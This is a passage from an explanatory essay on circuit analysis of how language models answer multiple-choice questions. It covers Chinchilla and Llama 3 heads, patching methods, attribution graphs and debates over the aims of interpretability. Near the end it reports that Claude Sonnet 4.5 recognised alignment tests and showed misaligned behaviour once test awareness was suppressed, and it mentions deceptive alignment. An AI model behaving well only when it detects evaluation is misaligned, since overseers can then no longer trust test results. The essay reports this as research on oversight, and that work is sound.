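| Later heads read the letter from its label | Attention patterns, direct effects and joint patching | Earlier tracing connects the label to the output |

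The chain may also include an unnecessary step. If an answer selection head already copies the letter B from the end of the option, it can raise the logit of B by itself, and attending to the label later would add little. In the example with white and grey, Wong and colleagues also copied the whole state at white's line break from prompt 1 to prompt 2. White was still correct, in first place, and labeled B in the text, but the logit of A rose by the full gap in Llama and by 76% of it in Qwen.

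The letter must therefore have come from the state at the line break, where prompt 1 had left an A. If the models had taken only the item number from there and looked up its label in the text, they would have found B. But this does not rule out later heads using the letter A to find the matching label. In prompt 2 that label is in front of grey, so searching by letter and copying the letter directly give the same answer.

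Recording the later heads while moving Claude's correct-answer feature from B to C would help test whether the chain is right. If it is, the heads' attention should move from the label B to the label C. If their attention stays on B while the answer changes to C, the letter must reach the output by another route. In any such test, the question would have to come before the options, because the model cannot mark an option's tokens as correct before it has processed the question.

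## Llama 3 with the options placed before the question

A model can mark an option as correct only after processing everything it needs to judge that option. The LessWrong forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such marks therefore cannot be the only way language models answer multiple-choice questions, and probably aren't the main one. The post combines a theoretical argument with an experiment on Llama 3 models.

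### Prompts that leave no room for the feature

The planet question can also come after its options:

```
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Jupiter
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Answer: (
```

Because of the causal mask, the model's states at the four options are the same whatever question follows. If the question asked for the largest planet instead, the answer would change from B to D, but the states at "Mercury" and "Jupiter" would not change. So no feature on those tokens can mark the correct answer. The state at "Mercury" may hold facts about the planet, but the model can compare them with the question only at later tokens. The same problem arises if the question comes first but an important detail follows the options.

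The author's other example is a question about which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. At the end of the first option, the model has not yet processed the second hand, so it cannot compute whether the first one wins.

The author describes the correct-answer feature as something like a score for how good an option is, and scores can handle many comparisons. If the question asks for the largest number, each option's score can be its size, and a later head can select the highest. But no fixed set of scores works for rock-paper-scissors, because paper would have to score higher than rock, scissors higher than paper, and rock higher than scissors.

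However, the scores need not be fixed. The model could always score the first hand 0, then score the second 1 if it beats the first and −1 if it loses. The winner would always have the higher score, so two hands are not a counterexample.

Suppose the options are three rock-paper-scissors hands, starting with paper and scissors, and the question is "Which hand beats the last one in the list?" Paper is correct if the last hand is rock, and scissors is correct if the last hand is paper. The model has to score the first two options before it reaches the third, so it cannot rank them correctly in both cases. The tokens of the last option could hold a pointer to the winner, but that pointer would not mark whether the last option itself is correct.

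### Nearly the same heads in both orders

These examples show that a model needs another method for some prompts, but it could still use a correct-answer feature whenever the question comes first. To test this, the author compared the heads that Llama 3 models use when the question comes before the options and when it comes after. The prompts were otherwise the same, with an opening sentence about a knowledgeable AI, four options labelled A to D, and the ending "Answer: (".

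The author tried four tasks: ARC-Easy, sums of two one-digit numbers, a vocabulary test that asks which word fits a definition, and a word-matching test like the one for Chinchilla. The comparison used three pairings of a model and a task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders:

| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | ARC-Easy |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Vocabulary |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Word matching |

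On ARC-Easy, the 70B model answered 98.6% of the questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The author reports that most models usually did slightly worse with the options first, though a few did better, and takes the small difference as evidence that correct-answer features don't play an important role. But the 70B model's error rate rose almost sixfold, from 1.4% to 8.2%. Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also favours models that can manage without these features, because a model that depended on them would do badly with the options first and be excluded.

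To find the important heads, the author followed Lieberum and colleagues and ranked heads by their average direct effect on the correct letter. For each pairing and each order, the author kept the top heads that together covered 80% of the direct effect. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical in all three pairings. The strongest heads were the same and ranked the same, and very few heads appeared on only one list.

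The author concludes that the models use a similar mechanism in both orders. Correct-answer features cannot work when the options come first, so the models must rely mainly on something else in either order.

### Correct-label and correct-newline heads

To classify the heads, the author measured how much value-weighted attention each one gave to different parts of the prompt, such as the label of the correct option, its content, or the line break after it. Most of the resulting types have a counterpart in Chinchilla:

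| Heads in Llama 3 | Where they attend | Closest type in Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-label heads | The label of the correct option | Correct-letter heads |
| Correct-newline heads | The line break after the correct option | None with a large direct effect |
| Late heads | The last few tokens of the prompt | Amplification heads |
| Single-answer heads | One particular option | Single-letter heads |
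| Constant heads | Presumably all options about equally | Uniform heads |

The correct-newline heads, the interesting addition, attend to roughly the same place as Chinchilla's content gatherers. They are on the list because they raise the correct letter's logit directly, while the main content gatherer works mostly through later heads. In this they are more like the heads Sun and colleagues found, which copy an option's identity from its line break. Tulchinskii and colleagues score their select-and-copy heads at the same token.

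Correct-label and correct-newline heads also provide different evidence about a correct-answer feature. The label B cannot hold a mark for Mercury in either order, so a correct-label head probably relies on a query that earlier heads helped to form. If those earlier heads supply "second option", the correct-label head works the same way whether they found Mercury by a mark or by comparing it with the question. We would therefore expect to find the same correct-label heads in both orders, whichever method the earlier heads use.

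When the question comes first, a line break can mark the correct option, so the overlap among correct-newline heads is more relevant. But even then, a head can have the same effect for two different reasons.

### One head with two possible inputs

Suppose a head's score for an option is the sum of two terms. One depends on a mark for correctness at the line break, and the other depends on how well the option's content matches the question, as represented in the query. With invented numbers, and a score of 0 for the other three options:

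| Order | Mark on Mercury | Match between Mercury and the question | Total score | Attention to Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 3 | 0 | 3 | 87% |
| Options first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 87% |

The head attends equally to Mercury in both rows. If it also copies the letter B with the same strength, its direct effect is the same, and so is its rank on both lists. The lists show which heads write the letter but not what makes them select an option.

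The author acknowledges this gap. A circuit that uses correct-answer features might work through indirect effects, which the lists leave out, or through the same heads that the model uses when the options come first. The author adds that the theoretical argument does not rule out that a model uses the feature in some cases, perhaps to support another mechanism, and that the experiment covers only the Llama 3 family. The experiment therefore cannot fully support the title's claim.

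### Evidence that the order changes the mechanism

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that inserted queries steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's choice when the question followed the list of options, but hardly at all when the question came first. They tested whether the model had already marked the matching item when the question came first by moving the mark to an item that didn't match the question.

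Take a list with an apple, a bus and a cat, in a prompt that asks for the vehicle. The experiment combines two changes:

1. At the last two tokens, insert the states from a prompt that asks for the fruit in the same list.
2. Replace the states of the cat with those from a prompt that asks for the animal, where the cat is the right answer. Replace the states of the other items with those from prompts in which they are wrong answers.

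Only the cat now has a mark, although neither the original question nor the inserted states specify an animal. When the question came first, the model consistently chose the cat if the researchers made the first change in early to middle layers. In later layers, the inserted states already contain the decision from the other prompt. When the question came last, moving the states had little effect, as expected if the items had no mark to move.

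When the question came first, the model still used its other method to some extent. Queries from these prompts contained some of the condition, and when the researchers inserted them into prompts with the question last, the model selected the described item in 39.8% of cases. The two mechanisms seem to operate together, with the marks usually having more influence when the question comes first.

When the question comes last, the heads that match a condition against the items are hard to replace. In a multiple-choice version of the task, Sen Sharma and colleagues restricted 45 of these heads, at the final position, to reading only the start-of-text token. Accuracy on questions the intact model answered correctly fell from 100% to 0.4%, while doing the same to 45 random heads had no effect. Guessing would score above 0.4%, so the intervention probably disrupted more than the choice between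 options.

They also tested what information those heads use. They inserted a query for a fruit, then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. So the keys encode what each item is, which a model can work out before it has processed the question. An options-first prompt requires this kind of match between the query and the keys.

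The test with the moved mark used lists in which the model answers with the item itself, so it is not direct evidence about correct-newline heads. Wong and colleagues' evidence is closer to the disputed case, because one of their models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, is also in the LessWrong post. With the question first, a single direction at the line breaks after the options strongly affected which letter that model chose. They also found that the state at a label depends on whether the option before it was correct, especially in the middle layers. Information about correctness therefore spreads to later tokens, where other heads could read it.

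Neither result shows how much the model depends on a correct-answer feature. Wong and colleagues did not test prompts with the options first, so we cannot compare the direction's effect between the two orders.

### Moving a passage instead of the question

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the effect of giving models information late in the prompt. They used reading tests, in which each question depends on a passage, and moved the passage from the beginning of the prompt to the end while keeping the question before the options. Average accuracy over 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters fell from 69.3% to 54.5%. Accuracy without any passage was 52.8%, so the models gained very little from a passage that came after the options.

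The final position can still attend to the passage and every option. The models' poor results suggest that they normally evaluate the options as they process them and have trouble doing so at the end instead. Unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the drop, since five solved examples in the new order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could still repeat the options accurately.

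Ok and Lee then changed what the options could contain:

| Prompt and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, but options cannot attend to it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with option states from the passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Inserting the option states recovered 6 of the 14.7 lost points, which shows that those states carry useful information about how the options relate to the passage. The larger drop from blocking attention is harder to interpret, because the models scored 42.5%, which is worse than with no passage at all. The block must therefore have caused some damage beyond hiding the passage from the options.

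The researchers also compared these models with encoder models, which have no causal mask and showed no difference between the two orders. But those models scored only about 22% with four options, so they were unlikely to show a difference. Flan-T5, whose encoder also lets every token attend to every other, is a better comparison because it can do the task. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

The drop was larger on the tests with long passages, and a passage is usually much longer than a question, so a model may do better with a short question at the end, as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct does on ARC-Easy. Still, these results make it less likely that models ignore what they could have computed at the options, even if they can answer easy questions without it.

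### A patch that would decide between the explanations

One could test what the shared heads read with two question-first prompts that contain the same list of planets. The first asks which planet is closest to the Sun (B), and the second asks which is the largest (D). The experimenter runs the second prompt and saves every head's keys from the content of option A to the last line break. These keys then replace the corresponding keys in the first prompt, but only for attention from the final position. The values stay the same, so the patch cannot bring in a letter from the second prompt. The experimenter copies the keys before the model applies its position encoding, so they get the first prompt's positions even if the questions differ in length.

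| How the model selects an option | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| By a mark for correctness in the keys | D |
| By matching the question against the option's content | B |
| By both | B or D, with a higher logit for D than before |

Running the same patch with the options first provides a check, because the keys at the options are then identical for both questions and the patch should change nothing.

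Patching the queries instead would be less informative, because earlier heads may have brought the answer to the final position before the correct-label and correct-newline heads act. A query that already contains "fourth option" would direct attention to D regardless of how the model had found Jupiter.

The experimenter should also record where the shared heads attend. If the patch moves the attention of the correct-newline heads from Mercury to Jupiter, the same heads use marks when the question comes first and must use something else when it comes last. If the heads still attend to Mercury and the model still answers Mercury, the LessWrong post is right about these models, although the lists of heads were not enough to establish it.

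## What the cases show about analysing circuits in large models

Lieberum and colleagues ask in their title whether circuit analysis scales, and the answer depends on what "scale" means. It could mean that the tools run on a large model, or that they also find the components that matter there. In the most demanding sense, the findings must together form a description that predicts what the model does with new inputs.

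The tools ran on Chinchilla, and Nanda writes that nothing fundamentally broke at scale, "though it was a massive infra pain". At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, while widely used AI chips of the time, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, held 80 gigabytes, so even reading a single activation takes some engineering. Rahtz and Mikulik designed the first version of the code for small models, and Kramár then extensively redesigned it for large ones.

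The search for components also partly worked. Patching 45 components together showed that they are nearly sufficient to set the letter. But the researchers chose them by direct effect, which favours components near the output, and they describe the rest of the circuit as undiscovered. Tracing backwards from the correct-letter heads revealed a few more heads that shape their queries, but it did not explain how the model picks out the right option.

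The description predicted behaviour less well. It held for new separators but only partly for random letters. Lieberum and colleagues call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory", and add that the field has become better at tracing where information flows than at working out what the information is.

This is a serious limitation because they hoped such methods could help detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal undesirable intentions. The worry is how such a model would behave in situations nobody has tested, so a description that holds only for familiar prompts is of little help.

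### Whether size is to blame

Nanda guesses that features are "pretty messy at all scales", not just in large models. The study left him mildly more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments produce results much faster.

Some later evidence fits his guess. Qwen3-8B seems to mix an option's position with alphabetical order, and OLMo's middle layers favour A to D even when the labels are other letters. GPT-2 small is about 600 times smaller than Chinchilla, yet its circuit for identifying indirect objects contains more than two dozen heads and leaves the MLPs unexplained, as *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out.

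But these studies used different methods on different tasks, so they can't show whether larger models are messier. A fair comparison would repeat the random-letter test on the correct-letter heads of several models from one family. This was impossible with Chinchilla, because its smaller versions could not answer by letter, but it is possible now that small open models can learn the format.

A reader of Nanda's post asked whether longer training would make the features cleaner. Lieberum thought either outcome was possible. He thought training would probably also have to randomise the labels, and that a model with limited capacity would likely still spread the computation over several components.

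### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" and urge others to automate it. Nanda calls it a "many month manual slog". Part of the problem is computing time. For each pair of prompts, measuring the total effect of every head at the final position takes a separate run for each of Chinchilla's 80 × 64 = 5,120 heads, so 128 pairs take 655,360 runs. The Chinchilla team avoided this by ranking components by direct effect, which takes one run per prompt, and then patching only the top 45 individually.

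Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a much cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes with each number in an activation:

```
estimated effect = (activation on prompt 2 − activation on prompt 1)
                   · gradient on prompt 1
```

Suppose a head's output consists of two numbers, which change by 0.5 and −0.2 between the prompts, and the gradient is (2, 1). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. One backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for all components at all positions. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the estimate takes about as much as 4 forward passes instead of 5,120.

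The saving is far greater for smaller units. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Patching them one at a time, at one run per second, would take about 85 years.

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly with the patched activation, which is a poor assumption for attention. In the invented example from earlier, the head's query pointed at the key for C, which received 0.999 of the attention. If a patch turns the query towards A, attention on C falls almost to zero. But softmax is nearly flat when one label has almost all the attention, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.01, and attribution patching would almost miss the patch's effect.

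Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. However, the correction applies only when the query or key itself is patched. A content gatherer changes a later head's query, so the gradient used to estimate the effect of its output still passes through the flat part of the later head's softmax, and the estimate may be far too low. A researcher might still have to find such a head by starting from the correct-letter heads and working backwards.

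A different error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose they are 1.0 and −0.9, so the total effect is 0.1. If the approximation makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the total appears to be 0.01. This could have happened with Chinchilla's two strongest components, since their total effects were much smaller than their direct effects. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the results.

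For Chinchilla's heads, the costs per pair of prompts would be roughly as follows, counting a backward pass as two forward passes:

| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every head at the final position | 5,120 forward | 5,120 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| With the attention correction | Fewer than 2 more forward | Under 6 |
| With GradDrop as well | Up to 80 more backward | Under 166 |

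Reusing intermediate results can cut the computation GradDrop needs by about half. The researcher then patches the highest-ranked components individually to remove false positives. Missed components are harder to find, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly with single pairs of prompts. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, but they did not use it to repeat the Chinchilla study.

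Attribution patching would have made it possible to search the whole model for components with large total effects, including those with no direct effect. It would not have explained why so many total effects were negative when B was correct, because it estimates those same effects. Nor would it have shown what any head's query encodes.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses gradient-based estimates to trace circuits through individual MLP neurons. On a test of whether a verb agrees with its subject, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. This approach might show what happens inside the 13 MLPs that Lieberum and colleagues treated as single units.

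### What attribution graphs leave out

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) automate more of the analysis. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, a program draws an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect each other and the output.

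Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt so that these effects can be added together. The graph therefore doesn't show why a head attends where it does.

This is why the first analysis of the question about the end of World War II could trace the letter B to its label but could not explain why the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

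Query-key attribution, which Kamath and colleagues later applied to the same question, fills part of this gap. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now offers an automated version for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It uses a method from the research group OpenMOSS to generate graphs that include attention and list the pairs of query and key features behind it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 could answer multiple-choice questions, so Qwen3-1.7B may be large enough for a first test.

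Analysing circuits still takes a lot of manual work. A program can prune a graph to about a tenth of its nodes, though the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour and often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Many of the features are also narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which they say is labour-intensive and probably loses information.

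Researchers must also treat the graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening on the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar in the graph's version of the model and in the original, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Training the transcoder also takes a lot of compute, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that this training may be unnecessary, since ordinary neurons gave similar results in one of the case studies from this line of work. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes automating the forming and testing of hypotheses as well, but so far it offers only a plan and proposed experiments.

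### The sceptical reading

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use the Chinchilla study as evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Hendrycks also led the creation of MMLU, the benchmark used in the study. He and Hiscott write that the researchers needed months of intensive work to find a group of neurons involved in one task. These neurons did worse when the task format changed "just slightly", so the explanation was only partial and other parts of the model must be involved.

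They are right about the labour and about the explanation being partial, but wrong on some details. The 45 components are attention heads and whole MLPs, not neurons. Slight format changes, such as using semicolons in place of line breaks, made no significant difference. The clear drop came with random letters, in a test of the correct-letter heads alone. Reducing those heads' queries and keys to three dimensions may have caused part of the drop, so it doesn't show that other parts of the model must be involved.

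But the objection doesn't depend on these details. A team at a leading AI company spent months on how a model names the letter of an answer it has already chosen. They did not study how the model knows the answer, and they still could not explain several of their measurements. At that rate, nobody could describe everything a large model does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the goal may be impossible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks lie. The pseudocode for the correct-letter heads, for example, is short and readable, but it goes wrong with unfamiliar labels because it leaves out the lengths of the vectors.

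An explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to compress the whole model. Reducing a head's queries and keys to three dimensions simplifies them greatly, and on ordinary prompts the three dimensions work as well as the full vectors. The terabytes a model takes up are a much stronger argument against a complete description of the model than against an accurate description of how it picks a letter.

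Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study representations (patterns of activity across many neurons) rather than individual components. Research on multiple-choice questions already combines the two approaches. Sun and colleagues, for instance, found a single direction in the model's activations at the end of each option, then identified the heads that respond to it.

### Replications and uses

Outsiders cannot inspect Chinchilla, so the Chinchilla study is useful mainly if its findings hold in other models. Researchers have since found related heads in several open models. The LessWrong post on correct-answer features used the same ranking method on Llama 3 and found counterparts for most of Chinchilla's head types. Researchers who know which types to look for can skip some of the exploration that made the first study so slow.

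The replications also show that each new model needs its own analysis. Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm, and replications have so far found only a partial match. Some of Llama's important heads read the line break after an option, while Chinchilla's mostly read the label, so researchers can't assume that the Chinchilla circuit diagram fits another model.

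These studies also have not moved far beyond Chinchilla's size. The largest open models in them have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The studies show that researchers can repeat such analyses at 70 billion parameters, but they provide little evidence about models many times larger.

Attribution graphs have spread in a similar way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions. This makes the method easier to check, although the basic version still does not show why attention heads attend where they do.

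Partial knowledge of a circuit can also be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford reply to sceptics, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. The gains are more modest for multiple-choice questions. Reading the answer from the best select-and-copy head helped some models a great deal on HellaSwag, but hardly at all on MMLU.

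### Whether a full description is still the aim

Interpretability researchers disagree about how ambitious their goals should be. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, early 2025), which has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said that the methods still needed conceptual and practical improvement.

By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had produced the Chinchilla study, had changed its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It says near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach", but does not rule it out or call for such work to stop. Wiblin is blunter, calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead" in his introduction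 to an interview with Nanda.

The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers then subtracted a vector associated with test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

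The example is good evidence that incomplete understanding can be useful, but it does not support circuit analysis, because the researchers could subtract the vector without knowing which heads read it. Their method is close to the work on representations that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

The team also wants researchers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests of whether the work is getting closer to its real goal. It regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations without learning whether this made the autoencoders useful. The team tested a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it largely false.

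The random-letter test in the Chinchilla study meets this standard fairly well, because it checked a concrete prediction and showed that the "Nth item" explanation was incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues would have learned much less if they had stopped at the neat three-dimensional plot.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding. It compares a mechanistic explanation to a software debugger, which can reveal a programmer's mistaken assumptions faster than printing out values. It also argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

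As evidence of progress, the post cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head). The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which handles behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each. But the researchers found the smaller circuits in new models they had trained to be easier to interpret, and the post acknowledges that this approach cannot by itself scale to the most advanced models.

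A model trained this way to answer multiple-choice questions might contain a correct-letter head that a person could understand completely. That would show one clean way to do the task, but Chinchilla might still do it differently. The post suggests linking such a model's representations to those of an existing model on a narrow range of inputs. Multiple-choice questions would suit this approach well, because researchers could check the result against heads they already know about.

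A commenter on the post doubts that even a less complete version of the goal is realistic. One reason is self-repair, a backup behaviour that may have distorted the total effects in Chinchilla. Another is that some heads push against the right answer, as some of Chinchilla's components do. A circuit description that omits either effect may explain a correct answer but fail to predict the result of an intervention.
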